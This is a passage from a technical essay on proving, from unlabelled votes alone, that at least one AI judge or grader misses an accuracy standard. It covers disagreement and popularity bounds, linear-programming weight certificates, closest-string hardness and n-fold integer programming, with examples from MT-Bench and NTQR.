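The MT-Bench comparisons show how the votes can tighten a per-label limit. In the item-by-item list that Corrada-Emmanuel published in October 2025, the smallest response totals are 5 for A, 10 for B and 2 for "tie", and the totals alone allow both judges to reach two thirds on every label. Suppose both judges exceed 62.5% on every label. Then the key has at most 7 A items, 15 B items and 3 ties. These add up to 25, the number of comparisons, so they must be the key totals. The benchmark's team needs at least 10 of the 15 B items right, so all ten of its B answers must be right. GPT-4 needs at least 5 of the 7 A items right, so all five of its A answers must be right. But on one comparison the team answered B and GPT-4 answered A, and they cannot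 both be right. One key with 6 A items, 16 B items and 3 ties does allow both judges to reach 62.5% on every label, so the votes lower the limit from 66.7% to 62.5%.

The alarm class documented in the NTQR package still uses response totals and leaves item-level pair counts to "future classes". The documentation also announces a switch to linear programming, which should answer the alarm question in less than a second. By contrast, it describes solving for the full set of evaluations as "tractable but impractical".

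The integer program for a whole-test standard was in use long before AI judges. The Closest String problem is to decide whether some string differs from each of k given strings in at most d places. Here the given strings are the judges' lists of labels, the string to find is the answer key, and d is the number of errors a judge may make, $(1-\tau)Q$ rounded down. *New Algorithm for Combinatorial n-folds and Applications* (2024) credits the program to Gramm and colleagues, and *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications* (2017) dates their algorithm to 2003. *Parameterized Resiliency Problems via Integer Linear Programming* (2016) calls it the standard program for the problem. The program's unknowns, like $x_{p,\ell}$, count the columns of each type that receive each character.

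Researchers who study strings also merge columns that differ only in the names of their characters. A whole-test alarm can do the same, since it depends only on which judges agree. For three judges and three labels, the 27 vote patterns reduce to five groupings: all three agree, one of the three stands alone (three cases), or all three differ. A per-label alarm can't merge patterns this way, because a judge's accuracy on A depends on which items are truly A. *A Simple Algorithm for Combinatorial n-Fold ILPs Using the Steinitz Lemma* (2025) covers a more general problem in which each string has its own distance limit, which corresponds to a separate standard for each judge.

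### Counting disagreements

A solver is often unnecessary for a whole-test standard. If two judges disagree on D of the Q items, at most one of them is right on each of those D items, and both can be right on the rest. Together they have at most 2Q − D correct answers, so at least one of them has no more than

$$Q - \lceil D/2 \rceil.$$

No stronger conclusion follows from two judges' votes, because both judges get this score if the answer key marks them right wherever they agree and splits their disagreements between them as evenly as possible.

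The formula for response totals has the same form, but D is the number of answers one judge would have to change to match the other's totals. That number is never larger than the number of disagreements and can be much smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel. The table compares the two limits for four pairs of judges.

| Pair of judges | Items | Difference between totals | Disagreements | Limit from totals | Limit from votes |
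|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges who never agree | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| MT-Bench team and GPT-4 | 25 | 8 | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo, arithmetic | 281 | 207 | 209 | 177 | 176 |
| Judges 1 and 3, NTQR simulation | 20 | 2 | 9 | 19 | 15 |

For the arithmetic graders, the votes add almost nothing. Mistral accepted an answer that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 208 times, and the reverse happened once, so the totals already reveal nearly all the disagreement. In the simulation, the judges' errors go in all directions and mostly cancel in the totals. (The MT-Bench row uses the pair counts from September 2025. The October list has 11 disagreements, which lowers the limit from 20 to 19.)

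The argument extends to any number of judges. On an item with pattern p, the judges who are right all gave the same label, so there are at most as many of them as voted for the most popular label. Adding this up over the test and dividing by NQ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{Q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Q}\sum_p n_p\,\frac{\max_\ell |\{i : p_i=\ell\}|}{N},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of items judge i has right. In words, the judges' mean accuracy cannot exceed the mean share of votes held by the most popular label. At least one judge is at or below the mean, so the bound also applies to the worst judge. For two judges it is the disagreement bound again, before rounding, since the most popular label has all the votes when they agree and half when they don't.

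### When pairs are not enough

Three judges might give three different labels to every item. On a 12-item test, for example, the patterns ABC, BCA and CAB could each occur four times. Every judge then uses each label four times, so going by the response totals alone, all three could be perfect. Each pair disagrees on all 12 items, which proves that at least one judge in the pair has at most six right. No pair can prove more, because any two judges could have six right each if the third had none. But only one of the three can be right on any item, so they have at most 12 correct answers in total, and at least one judge has at most four. If the user requires 40% accuracy, which means at least five correct answers, only the comparison of all three judges proves a violation.

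An example close to this appears in the documentation of NTQR, which includes a simulated test of 300 items with five labels and three judges. Apparently because of a coding error, each judge gives one label most of the time, whatever the correct answer is. The three judges all differ on 214 items, exactly two agree on 85, and all three agree on one. The votes for the most popular label on each item therefore add up to 214 + 170 + 3 = 387 of the 900. The judges can't have more correct votes than that between them, so at least one judge is right on no more than 129 items, or 43%.

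The votes of the pair that disagrees most, on 276 items, prove only a limit of 162 correct answers, or 54%. The response totals of all three judges would allow each of them 153 correct answers. So a user who required 50% accuracy would need all three judges' item-by-item votes to prove a violation. The alarm would be right, since the simulation's settings imply that the judges were correct on only about 12% to 17% of the items.

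With four judges, two labels are enough for pairwise checks to miss a violation. Suppose the vote patterns AABB, ABAB and ABBA each occur four times on a 12-item test, so that the judges split two against two in each of the three possible ways. Any two judges agree on four items and disagree on eight, so at least one of them has at most eight correct answers. But exactly two of the four judges are right on every item, whatever the answer key. Together they have 24 correct answers, so at least one judge has at most six.

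| Judges considered | Limit on the worst of them |
|---|---|
| Any two | 8 of 12 |
| Any three | 8 of 12 |
| All four | 6 of 12 |

Checking three judges at a time does no better than checking two here. If the key always follows the majority among judges 1, 2 and 3, each of them has eight items right and judge 4 has none. A standard of 60% therefore triggers the alarm only if the user considers all four judges at once. With response totals, by contrast, checking every pair is enough for a per-label standard with two labels. NTQR's documentation describes this geometrically, with each larger group of judges cutting more corners off the set of possible scores.

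### Giving judges different weights

Adding a judge can weaken the popularity bound. For the three graders of PaLM 2's arithmetic, the most popular label holds 72% of the votes on average, while Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo alone give a limit of 62.8% before rounding. Including Claude weakens the bound because there are only two labels, so when the other two graders disagree, Claude's vote must match one of theirs and raises that label's share of the votes. It would be better to give Claude's votes a weight of zero.

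In general, we can give each judge i a weight $\lambda_i$, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A weighted average of the judges' accuracies is never below the smallest accuracy. On each item, the combined weight of the judges who are right is at most the combined weight behind the best-supported label. Therefore

$$\min_i \frac{c_i}{Q} \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{c_i}{Q} \;\le\; \frac{1}{Q}\sum_p n_p \max_\ell \sum_{i\,:\,p_i=\ell}\lambda_i.$$

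Anyone can compute the right-hand side from the votes. If it is below τ, the weights are a certificate that at least one judge has missed a whole-test standard of τ. Equal weights give the popularity bound, and a weight of ½ on each of two judges gives the disagreement bound for that pair.

Sometimes the best weights are unequal even among the judges that are counted. Suppose five judges each give eight items one of two labels. Judge 1 agrees with only judge 2 on the first two items, only judge 3 on the next two, only judge 4 on the next two, and only judge 5 on the last two. The other three judges choose the opposite label each time. The majority on every item is therefore three of five, so equal weights on all the judges give a limit of 60%. The best limit from equal weights on any subset is 56.25%, using judge 1 and any three of the others. But if judge 1's vote counts double, every item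 becomes a three-to-three tie and the limit drops to 50%. No weights can lower it further, because an answer key that matches each side on one item of each pair gives every judge exactly four right answers out of eight.

Linear programming explains why a good choice of weights always exists. The *linear relaxation* keeps all the conditions of the integer program but allows fractional counts. For a whole-test standard, it looks for the highest accuracy t that all the judges could share:

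$$\max\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_p x_{p,p_i}\ge tQ,\qquad \sum_\ell x_{p,\ell}=n_p,\qquad x_{p,\ell}\ge 0.$$

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one unknown for each condition of the first. Here the dual has a weight $\lambda_i$ for each judge and a number $\mu_p$ for each vote pattern:

$$\min\ \frac1Q\sum_p n_p\,\mu_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_p \ge \sum_{i\,:\,p_i=\ell}\lambda_i \ \text{ for every } p,\ell,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

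The smallest permitted $\mu_p$ is the weight behind the best-supported label, so solving the dual means finding the weights that give the lowest bound. By the duality theorem, the two programs have the same optimal value, so the best weights give the exact limit of the linear relaxation. Whenever the relaxation cannot reach the required accuracy, some set of weights proves it.

Resch, Yuan and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Bounds on List-Decodable and List-Recoverable Zero-Rate Codes*, proved the same equality for error-correcting codes. They studied how small a ball can be and still contain several codewords, where the distance between two words is the number of places in which they differ. If the codewords are the judges' answers and the centre of the ball is the key, the relative radius is 1 minus the accuracy of the worst judge. Corrada-Emmanuel has compared the alarms to error-detecting codes,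 and this correspondence supports the comparison when the standard applies to the whole test.

The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player picks the centre and the other picks the weights, and uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that the order of play doesn't matter. The theorem applies only because the centre may use fractional labels. Rounding these to whole labels weakens the result by at most as many items as there are judges.

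Resch and colleagues also show that for a given number of judges and labels, the best weights always come from a finite list that doesn't depend on the votes. As long as each vote pattern keeps the same best-supported label, the bound is a linear function of the weights, so its minimum lies at a corner of the region where this holds. With three judges, the corners are (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½), (0, ½, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), plus those that put all the weight on one judge, which give a useless bound of 100%. The limit of the relaxation for three judges is therefore the lowest of the three disagreement bounds and the popularity bound, which can be found without a solver.

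Balsubramani and Freund (2015) use the same duality to make predictions in *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*. They assume that labelled data provide a minimum accuracy for each of several two-label classifiers, then look for the predictions with the smallest worst-case error. The solution depends on a non-negative weight for each classifier. In their first example, three classifiers label three items, each classifier gets two items right, and on each item two classifiers agree against the third. The popularity bound is exactly two thirds, so the classifiers can only reach that accuracy if the majority is right on every item. The minimum accuracies therefore determine the whole answer key. An alarm set at exactly two thirds would not go off, although only this key is consistent with that threshold.

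Another of Balsubramani and Freund's examples has six classifiers and six items. Three classifiers each have at least four items right. The other three always vote alike and each have at least five right. A majority vote of all six gets the sixth item wrong, and so does a vote among the three better classifiers. The best weighting counts the three weaker classifiers equally and ignores the others. The weaker classifiers split two against one on every item, so they can have at most 12 correct answers in total. Since each must have at least four, the total must be exactly 12, which again means their majority is right on every item.

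### Checking a certificate by hand

Finding good weights may take a computer, but checking the resulting proof takes only addition and multiplication. For each pattern, the checker adds up the weights of the judges that chose each label, takes the largest sum and multiplies it by the number of items with that pattern. The checker then adds up these products and compares the total with τQ, where τ is the required accuracy.

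In NTQR's 20-item simulation, for example, suppose the user requires 80% accuracy over the whole test, or 16 correct items, and the certificate gives judges 1 and 3 a weight of ½ each and judge 2 a weight of zero.

| Judges who agree | Items | Largest weight behind one label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 only | 5 | ½ | 2½ |
| 1 and 3 only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 only | 3 | ½ | 1½ |
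| None | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Total | 20 | | 15½ |

The total is less than 16, so at least one judge missed the standard. Since scores are whole numbers, the worst judge got at most 15 items right, and some answer key gives all three judges at least 15. Equal weights would have given a total of exactly 16, which would not have proved a violation of this standard.

Any non-negative weights that add up to 1 give a valid bound, so the checker doesn't have to trust whoever found them. Poor weights only make the bound too high to be useful. To avoid fractions, the checker can use whole-number weights and divide by their sum. For the five judges above, with weights 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, each of the eight items contributes 3. The sum is 24, and dividing by 6 gives a limit of 4 items.

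A per-label standard requires a weight $w_{i,\ell}$ for each judge on each label. If every judge met the standard, each difference $c_{i,\ell}-\tau q_\ell$ would be at least zero, and so would any weighted sum of them. The votes show that this is impossible if

$$\sum_p n_p \max_\ell \Big(\sum_{i\,:\,p_i=\ell} w_{i,\ell} \;-\; \tau\sum_i w_{i,\ell}\Big) < 0.$$

The duality theorem again guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the linear relaxation has no solution.

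For the arithmetic graders, the proof is very simple. It puts a weight of 1 on Mistral's accuracy on A (incorrect) and on GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on B (correct), and zero on everything else. With a standard of one half, an item contributes −½ if Mistral answered B and GPT-4 Turbo answered A, and +½ otherwise. There are 208 items of the first kind and 73 of the second, so the sum is −67.5 and the alarm is justified.

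The same proof works without the formula. For each of the 208 items, Mistral missed an A item if the true label is A, and GPT-4 Turbo missed a B item if it is B. To exceed 50% on these labels, the two models would need more hits than misses between them, but they have at least 208 misses and at most 73 hits. The highest standard they could both have met is therefore no more than 73/281, or 26.0%, compared with 26.3% from the response totals.

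We can also use a certificate to work out how many votes could be miscopied without invalidating the proof. Changing one recorded vote of judge $i$ raises a whole-test bound by at most $\lambda_i$ items. In the 20-item example, the total is half an item below the requirement, so one miscopied vote by judge 1 or judge 3 could invalidate the proof. For the arithmetic graders, one changed vote turns at most one miss into a hit, so at least 68 recorded votes would have to be wrong for both models to have exceeded 50%.

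When the alarm is silent, an answer key that lets every judge pass is equally easy to check. Neither kind of proof covers a narrow set of cases in which fractional counts satisfy the specification but whole numbers don't. For example, if the five judges had labelled only one item of each kind instead of two, the weights would still allow every judge two right answers out of four, but no actual answer key would give every judge more than one.

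## How the cost grows with judges, labels and items

When fractional counts satisfy the specification, checking whether real judges could also have satisfied it may require a search through whole numbers. This search takes exponential time in the worst case, but that case is rare for an alarm. An alarm has to find only one acceptable evaluation, which takes much less computation than listing every evaluation or trying every set of answer-key totals.

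### Listing, scanning and finding one

Each answer key belongs to exactly one evaluation, so with $R$ labels and $Q$ items, at most $R^Q$ evaluations remain possible once the votes are known. The number reaches this limit when every item has a different vote pattern. It can therefore grow exponentially with the number of items, and adding judges increases it when items that shared a vote pattern no longer do. NTQR's documentation estimates that roughly $Q^{R^{N+1}}$ evaluations are possible for $N$ judges before any votes are seen. This formula describes the growth well for few judges and long tests, but is far too high for many judges. With ten judges, two labels and 500 items, it gives about $10^{5527}$, while the exact count is about $10^{546}$.

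A scan of the key totals has $\binom{Q+R-1}{R-1}$ cases, regardless of the number of judges. This number grows slowly with the number of items and very fast with the number of labels. A hundred essays marked from 0 to 100 have about $9\times10^{58}$ possible key totals. Studying sequences can also increase the number of labels. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that the same equations apply to consecutive pairs of questions if each pair of labels is treated as a new label. For the 25 MT-Bench comparisons, this gives 24 pairs and nine labels, which raises the number of key totals from 351 to 10,518,300. Response totals don't require a scan, since the sum of the upper limits $\lfloor m_\ell/\tau\rfloor$ gives the answer with one division per label.

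The integer program that looks for one acceptable evaluation has $R^{N+1}$ unknowns, but it can omit those for patterns that never occurred. A test of $Q$ items has at most $\min(Q, R^N)$ different patterns, so at most $R\cdot\min(Q, R^N)$ unknowns remain. Once there are enough judges that $R^N$ exceeds $Q$, this limit is $RQ$ and grows with the number of items but not with the number of judges.

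| Judges, labels, items | Unknowns, all patterns | Unknowns, observed patterns (at most) | Key totals | Evaluations the votes can leave (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 25 | 27 | 27 | 351 | 3.6 × 10⁸ |
| 3, 3, 20 | 81 | 60 | 231 | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 4, 5, 100 | 3,125 | 500 | 4,598,126 | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |
| 10, 2, 500 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 501 | 3.3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

The difference between the third and last columns explains the plan to switch NTQR's alarm to linear programming. According to the documentation, the new version will use PuLP, a Python library for linear programming, and run in less than a second, but no test size is given for that time.

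### The closest string problem

For a whole-test standard, the alarm question is the closest string problem, with each judge allowed up to $d=\lfloor(1-\tau)Q\rfloor$ errors. Frances and Litman proved in 1997 that this problem is NP-hard even with two letters (cited in Fischer and Habib, 2026, *An Optimal Algorithm for Binary Closest String*). It is also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, because we can check a proposed key by counting each judge's errors. It is therefore NP-complete, and no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

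A silent alarm thus always has a short proof, the key, but a sounding alarm may not. If every violation had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. The weights from the linear program are short proofs, but only of violations that remain even when counts can be fractional.

In *Fine-Grained Equivalence for Problems Related to Integer Linear Programming*, Rohwedder and Węgrzycki (2024) convert any system of m equations with 0/1 coefficients and n 0/1 unknowns into a test with two labels, 2m + 4 judges and 6n items. All the judges can reach two-thirds accuracy on this test exactly when the system has a solution, so deciding whether they can is at least as hard as deciding whether the system has a solution.

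Two of these judges disagree on 4n items, and each may make only 2n errors. Their disagreements account for all the errors they are allowed, so both must be correct on the 2n items where they agree, which fixes the key there. The other judges' votes on those 2n items can then be set so that each makes a chosen number of errors, leaving each with its own error limit on the remaining items. With these individual limits, the judges' conditions can express the original equations, so an alarm at a fixed standard of two thirds is already NP-complete.

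Biologists who look for a common pattern in DNA sequences face the same problem, but usually with very few permitted errors. Fischer and Habib's algorithm suits this case. It starts with one judge's answers as the key, finds a judge who differs from the key on more than d items, and copies that judge's label for one of those items, chosen at random. If the current key differs from an acceptable one on i items, with i at most d, the step brings it closer with probability at least $i/(2d)$. The expected number of steps is at most $4^dQ^2$.

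AI judges are allowed far more errors. At a standard of 80% on 500 items, a judge may make $d = 100$ errors, and $4^d$ is about $1.6\times10^{60}$. The method also cannot prove a violation. When no acceptable key exists, it runs until the user stops it, and the user can then conclude only that such a key is very unlikely to exist.

The word "optimal" in the title rested on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve logical satisfiability problems. In October 2026 two papers disproved the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore the strong version too. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a still weaker hypothesis as a replacement. It rules out running times such as $2^{n^{0.9}}$ for satisfiability with n variables, but it is too coarse to separate $4^d$ from $3^d$. Frances and Litman's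 result doesn't depend on any of these hypotheses. Little has changed in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of the new kind gain nothing on general problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

### A fixed number of judges

The problem is hard only when the number of judges can grow. For a few judges, a simple program can go through the items one by one and record every combination of error counts that is possible under some answer key for the items so far. If each of $N$ judges may make up to $d$ errors, there are at most $(d+1)^N$ combinations. With $d = 100$, three judges have about a million combinations, which a program can easily handle, but ten judges have about $10^{20}$.

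In 2003, Gramm, Niedermeier and Rossmanith removed the number of items from the exponent of the running time. The number of unknowns in their integer program depends on the number of judges, not the number of items. With two labels and $N$ judges, merging each pattern with the one obtained by swapping the labels leaves $2^{N-1}$ groups, each with one free count. Hendrik Lenstra had proved in 1983 that integer programs with a fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time.

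Lenstra's method uses the fact that a convex region without lattice points must be thin in some direction. The lattice points lie on parallel planes, and only a few of these planes cross the region in that direction. The algorithm checks whether the region is thick in every direction. If so, it can find a lattice point by rounding. If not, it searches each of the few planes separately, which is a problem with one fewer dimension. For an alarm, a thin direction might mean that the total number of items whose true label is A, across three of the patterns, has to be 7, 8 or 9. The algorithm then tries each value in turn.

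The number of planes to examine has an upper limit called the flatness constant. Reis and Rothvoss (2023), in *The Subspace Flatness Conjecture and Faster Integer Programming*, lowered the bound on this constant to order $n\log^2(2n)$ for n unknowns, and *Strongly log-concave measures and lattices* (2026) lowers it further to $n\sqrt{\log n}$. Reis and Rothvoss also obtained a randomized algorithm that takes $(\log 2n)^{O(n)}$ time, where Kannan's earlier method took $n^{O(n)}$. Their algorithm follows Daniel Dadush's approach, which can cut the region along several directions at once. *Quantum Speedups for Integer Linear Programming* (2026) gives a bound with an explicit exponent, $2^{O(n)}(\log 2n)^{2n}$, for ordinary computers. But for the alarm with N judges, n is about $2^{N-1}$, so even the best of these bounds is doubly exponential in N.

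Lenstra's method treats the program as an arbitrary region and ignores the form of the vote table. For K observed patterns, the coefficients of the constraints can be arranged as

$$\begin{pmatrix} T_1 & T_2 & \cdots & T_K\\ \mathbf 1 & 0 & \cdots & 0\\ 0 & \mathbf 1 & \cdots & 0\\ \vdots & & \ddots & \vdots\\ 0 & 0 & \cdots & \mathbf 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column of blocks belongs to one vote pattern. The row of ones, $\mathbf 1$, makes that pattern's counts sum to $n_p$. The block $T_p$ has one row for each judge, with a 1 in the column for the label that judge gave. Only the top N rows combine counts from different patterns. Programs of this form are called combinatorial n-fold programs.

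In *Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications*, Knop, Koutecký and Mnich use this structure to improve an answer key one step at a time. They start with a blank key, where a blank doesn't count as an error for any judge. Each step changes some entries so that fewer blanks remain and every judge stays within d errors. If the key can be improved, it can be improved using a step whose maximum size doesn't grow with the number of items. The running time for N judges is $N^{O(N^2)}$ times a polynomial in the length of the test.

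*A Simple Algorithm for Combinatorial n-Fold ILPs Using the Steinitz Lemma* replaces the repeated improvements with a single pass through the items. The Steinitz lemma says that vectors with a known total can be ordered so that their running sums stay close to the straight line from zero to that total. If an acceptable key exists, the items can therefore be ordered so that each judge's errors accumulate at a nearly steady rate. For example, a judge with 100 errors in all has made about 50 after half the items. The algorithm only has to record how far each judge's error count is from the steady rate, and the largest deviation depends on the judges and patterns, not on the length of the test. For two labels, this reduces the bound to $2^{O(N^2)}$ times a polynomial in Q.

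The computation takes less time if few patterns occurred. Rohwedder and Węgrzycki give a running-time bound of $K^{O(N)}$ plus the time needed to read the votes, and *New Algorithm for Combinatorial n-folds and Applications* gives a similar bound for any number of labels.

| Method | Time for N judges, Q items and two labels |
|---|---|
| Recording all combinations of errors | $Q^{O(N)}$ |
| Lenstra's method with Reis and Rothvoss's bound | $N^{O(2^N)}$ × polynomial in Q |
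| n-fold improvement steps | $N^{O(N^2)}$ × polynomial in Q |
| Single pass with the Steinitz lemma | $2^{O(N^2)}$ × polynomial in Q |
| Few distinct patterns (K) | $K^{O(N)}$ + time to read the votes |

Nobody knows whether the N² in the exponent is necessary. Rohwedder and Węgrzycki prove that it can be improved for the two-label closest string problem if and only if it can be improved for several other problems. For example, an algorithm that took $2^{O(N^{1.9})}$ time for N judges would give the same improvement for integer programs with N constraints and small coefficients, and for well-known problems about covering and packing sets.

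*Bounded Integer Programming in Almost $N^{2d}$ Time* (Chen, Mao and Zhang, late 2026) improves a different part of the bound, the exponent for programs whose unknowns have upper limits. Here N is the largest coefficient and d is the number of constraints. The best earlier exponent for such programs grew with the square of d. The problem with two labels has this form because the number of truly B items in a pattern is $n_p$ minus the number of truly A items. The row equations therefore become upper limits on the unknowns, and only the accuracy conditions remain as constraints.

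In a sequel, *Even Faster Algorithms for Bounded Integer Programming*, Chen, Mao and Zhang (2026) reduce the exponent from 2d to 1.9602d with a randomized algorithm and to 1.99986d with a deterministic one. They credit the result to the language model GPT-6.2 Astra, which derived it from two earlier papers with almost no human input.

The size of the coefficients matters mainly for per-label standards, because a whole-test standard has coefficients of 1 and −1. A per-label standard of 4/5, multiplied by 5, has coefficients of 1 and −4, and a standard of 83% has 17 and −83. However, the new bounds assume a fixed number of constraints and include an unspecified factor that depends on that number. Dhar, Randolph and Węgrzycki (2026), in *Integer Programming with Polyhedral Constraints on the Image*, write this factor as f(d). The bounds therefore give no usable estimate of the running time for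 ten judges. Continuing research on tables with more labels includes *Canonical Truncation for Mixed-Integer and Combinatorial n-Fold Optimization* (2026), which studies programs where every block of unknowns has a prescribed sum, as the row equations require.

### Why a linear program is usually enough

All these bounds apply to the exact whole-number question. The linear relaxation avoids most of the difficulty because linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, even as the number of judges grows.

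If no fractional counts satisfy the specification, no whole-number counts do either, since the relaxation allows whole numbers too. An alarm based on the relaxation therefore never gives a false alarm. It can miss a violation, but for a whole-test standard the gap between the fractional and whole-number results is small.

Suppose K patterns occurred, and let the program maximise t, the accuracy that all N judges can share. Turn each judge's condition into an equation by subtracting a surplus $s_i\ge 0$:

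$$\sum_p x_{p,p_i} - s_i = tQ.$$

Together with the K row equations, this makes K + N equations. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, returns a corner of the region of solutions. At a corner, at most K + N unknowns can be positive. If more were positive, some of them could change slightly in either direction without violating an equation, so the point would lie in the middle of a line segment of solutions instead of at a corner.

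One of the positive unknowns is t, which is always at least 1/R because dividing every pattern equally among the labels gives each judge Q/R correct answers. So at most K + N − 1 of the counts $x_{p,\ell}$ are positive. Each of the K patterns has at least one positive count, so at most N − 1 patterns are split between labels. In every other pattern, all items have the same true label.

The split patterns still need whole numbers. Round their counts down, then give the leftover items, one each, to labels whose counts were fractional. No count falls by as much as a whole item. Within one pattern, a judge's correct answers are a single count, $x_{p,p_i}$, so the judge loses less than one item per split pattern. For two or more judges, some real answer key therefore gives every judge more than

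$$tQ-(N-1)$$

correct answers. With two judges the loss is less than one item, so the best real score is the fractional limit rounded down, in agreement with the formula $Q-\lceil D/2\rceil$ for two judges who disagree on D items.

A required accuracy above t sets off the alarm, and the weights from the dual program prove the violation. If the requirement is at least (N − 1)/Q below t, the rounded key proves that every judge could have met it. Only a requirement between these two values needs an integer solver, which typically takes a fractional count, say 3.4, and solves the program again, once with the count limited to 3 or less and once with 4 or more. It repeats this until it finds a solution in whole numbers or has ruled out every branch.

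For ten judges, the undecided range is nine items wide, which is 1.8 percentage points on a 500-item test but 45 points on a 20-item test. The guarantee is nearly useless on the short test, although an integer program for 20 items is small enough to solve directly.

### Rare labels

A per-label standard sets a separate condition for each judge on each label, which makes NR conditions, so a corner solution can split up to NR patterns. Rounding changes both $q_\ell$, the number of items that truly carry label $\ell$, and $c_{i,\ell}$, the number of those that judge $i$ has right. Each split pattern changes the difference $c_{i,\ell}-\tau q_\ell$ by less than one item, so a judge can fall up to NR items short of the requirement on a label.

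With ten judges and two labels, the shortfall can be up to 20 items. If 250 items truly carry the label, that is 8% of them. If only 20 do, the shortfall could cover all of them, so nothing is guaranteed. A longer test helps only if it contains more items with the rare label.

The relaxation never raises a false alarm, but when a label is rare it is more likely to miss a violation that whole numbers would reveal. Suppose two judges each answer B exactly once, on different items, and answer A on everything else. If the key has exactly one B item, the relaxation can treat each of the two disputed items as half B, so both judges get half of the B total right and meet a 50% standard. In a real key, at least one judge must get the B item wrong and score 0% on B, however many other items the test has. The judges could still pass at other key totals, for instance if every item is truly A.

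### When only pair counts are available

Pair counts contain less information than the full votes, but they can lead to a harder computation.

We know how many items have each voting pattern if we have the full votes, but with only pair counts, these numbers are unknowns too. For three judges and R labels, they form an R × R × R array. Summing over the third judge's labels gives the pair counts for the first two judges, and the other two pairs work the same way. Finding numbers that match all the pair counts is known in operations research as a three-way transportation problem.

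Two-way tables are much easier. According to *N-Fold Integer Programming*, the equations for their row and column sums are totally unimodular, which implies that every corner of the polytope has whole-number coordinates, so a linear program that stops at a corner never returns fractions. The table of vote patterns against true labels has this property when its row and column totals are the only constraints, but adding the accuracy conditions can produce fractions. Three-way tables do not always have this property, and deciding whether a whole-number array with given line sums exists is NP-complete if all three sides can grow.

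De Loera and Onn proved the stronger result that any polytope defined by whole-number equations can be represented as a three-way table with only three layers, with lattice points matching one to one. As *Combinatorics and Geometry of Transportation Polytopes* (2013) explains, they first use binary expansions to break up large coefficients, then encode the equations as a three-way table with limits on some entries, and finally replace those limits with line sums. With three judges, the layers would be one judge's three possible labels, while the other two judges would choose from long lists of labels. Working out which votes could have produced the counts for each pair of judges can then be as hard as solving any integer program.

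The difficulty comes from long lists of labels. *Convex Integer Maximization via Graver Bases* shows, using n-fold methods, that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if two sides of the array are fixed and only the third can grow. With three judges and two labels, the problem is trivial because the pair counts leave only one free number. Adding k to the counts of AAA, ABB, BAB and BBA and subtracting k from the other four changes no pair count. The two four-item tests used earlier to show that pair counts are incomplete differ in this way, with k = 1.

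Even with two labels, pair counts determine a smaller share of the pattern counts as judges are added. Ten judges have 1,024 possible patterns, but the pair counts determine only 56 independent numbers, including the response totals and the size of the test, which leaves 968 free. Pair counts also don't show which patterns occurred, so the program can leave out only those ruled out by a pair count of zero. For 30 judges and 500 items, the full votes leave at most 1,000 unknowns, while pair counts alone can leave more than two billion. Pair counts still give the disagreement bound for each pair, but anyone who plans to run an alarm should keep the item-by-item votes.

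### Ten judges, two labels and 500 items

Suppose ten judges label 500 items A or B. They agree on 300 items, 150 with each label. On each of the other 200, they split seven to three, and no two of these items have the same pattern of labels. Each judge is in the minority 60 times, and every group of three that forms a minority does so twice, once choosing A and once choosing B. Only 202 of the 1,024 possible patterns occur.

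| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Possible evaluations before the votes | about 10⁵⁴⁶ |
| Consistent evaluations | 3.7 × 10⁶⁴ |
| Key totals | 501 |
| Unknown counts, all patterns | 2,048 |
| Unknown counts, observed patterns | 404 |
| Unknown counts after merging mirror images | 202 |

Listing the consistent set at a million evaluations per second would take about 10⁵¹ years. Scanning the 501 key totals takes almost no time but finds nothing, because every judge used each label 250 times and so, judging by the response totals alone, all of them could be perfect.

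The general bounds for exact algorithms do not help either. At a required accuracy of 80%, each judge may make up to 100 errors, so the ten judges have about $10^{20}$ possible combinations of error counts. After merging, the program has 101 free counts, so the factor $(\log 2n)^{2n}$ in the newest bound for Lenstra's method is about $10^{146}$ with natural logarithms.

The linear program has 202 counts and the shared accuracy t as its unknowns, with 101 row equations and ten conditions for the judges, which is a small problem for ordinary software. This example can also be solved by hand. Averaged equally over the judges, the 300 unanimous items add at most 300 correct answers and the other 200 add at most 200 × 0.7 = 140. So at least one judge has no more than 440 items right, or 88%. A key that always follows the majority gives every judge exactly 440. The alarm therefore sounds at a required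 accuracy of 90% but not at 88%, and neither case needs an integer solver.

Real minorities would be less evenly spread, and the fractional limit might be 431.4 correct answers. Any requirement of 432 or more would then set off the alarm. By the rounding argument, some key would give every judge at least 423 correct answers, so no requirement up to 423 would set it off. An integer solver would be needed only for requirements from 424 to 431, or 84.8% to 86.2%.

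## What extra knowledge or assumptions add

Votes alone can show that at least one judge failed, but not which one. Information that rules out some answer keys can make it possible to identify the judge that failed. A user may know how many items carry each label, have a few items checked by hand, or know that the correct answers obey some rule. Each addition leaves fewer possible answer keys, but the conclusion then depends on the added information being true.

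### Known key totals

In NTQR's ten-item example, one judge answers A twice and B eight times, and the other answers A three times and B seven times. If the standard is more than 50% correct on each label, the alarm is silent, because both judges can pass if the answer key has at most three A items. But if the user knows that half the items are truly A, the alarm sounds. The judge with two A answers has at most two of the five A items right, or 40%. The other judge could still have three of the five A items and all five B items right, so the user also learns which judge failed.

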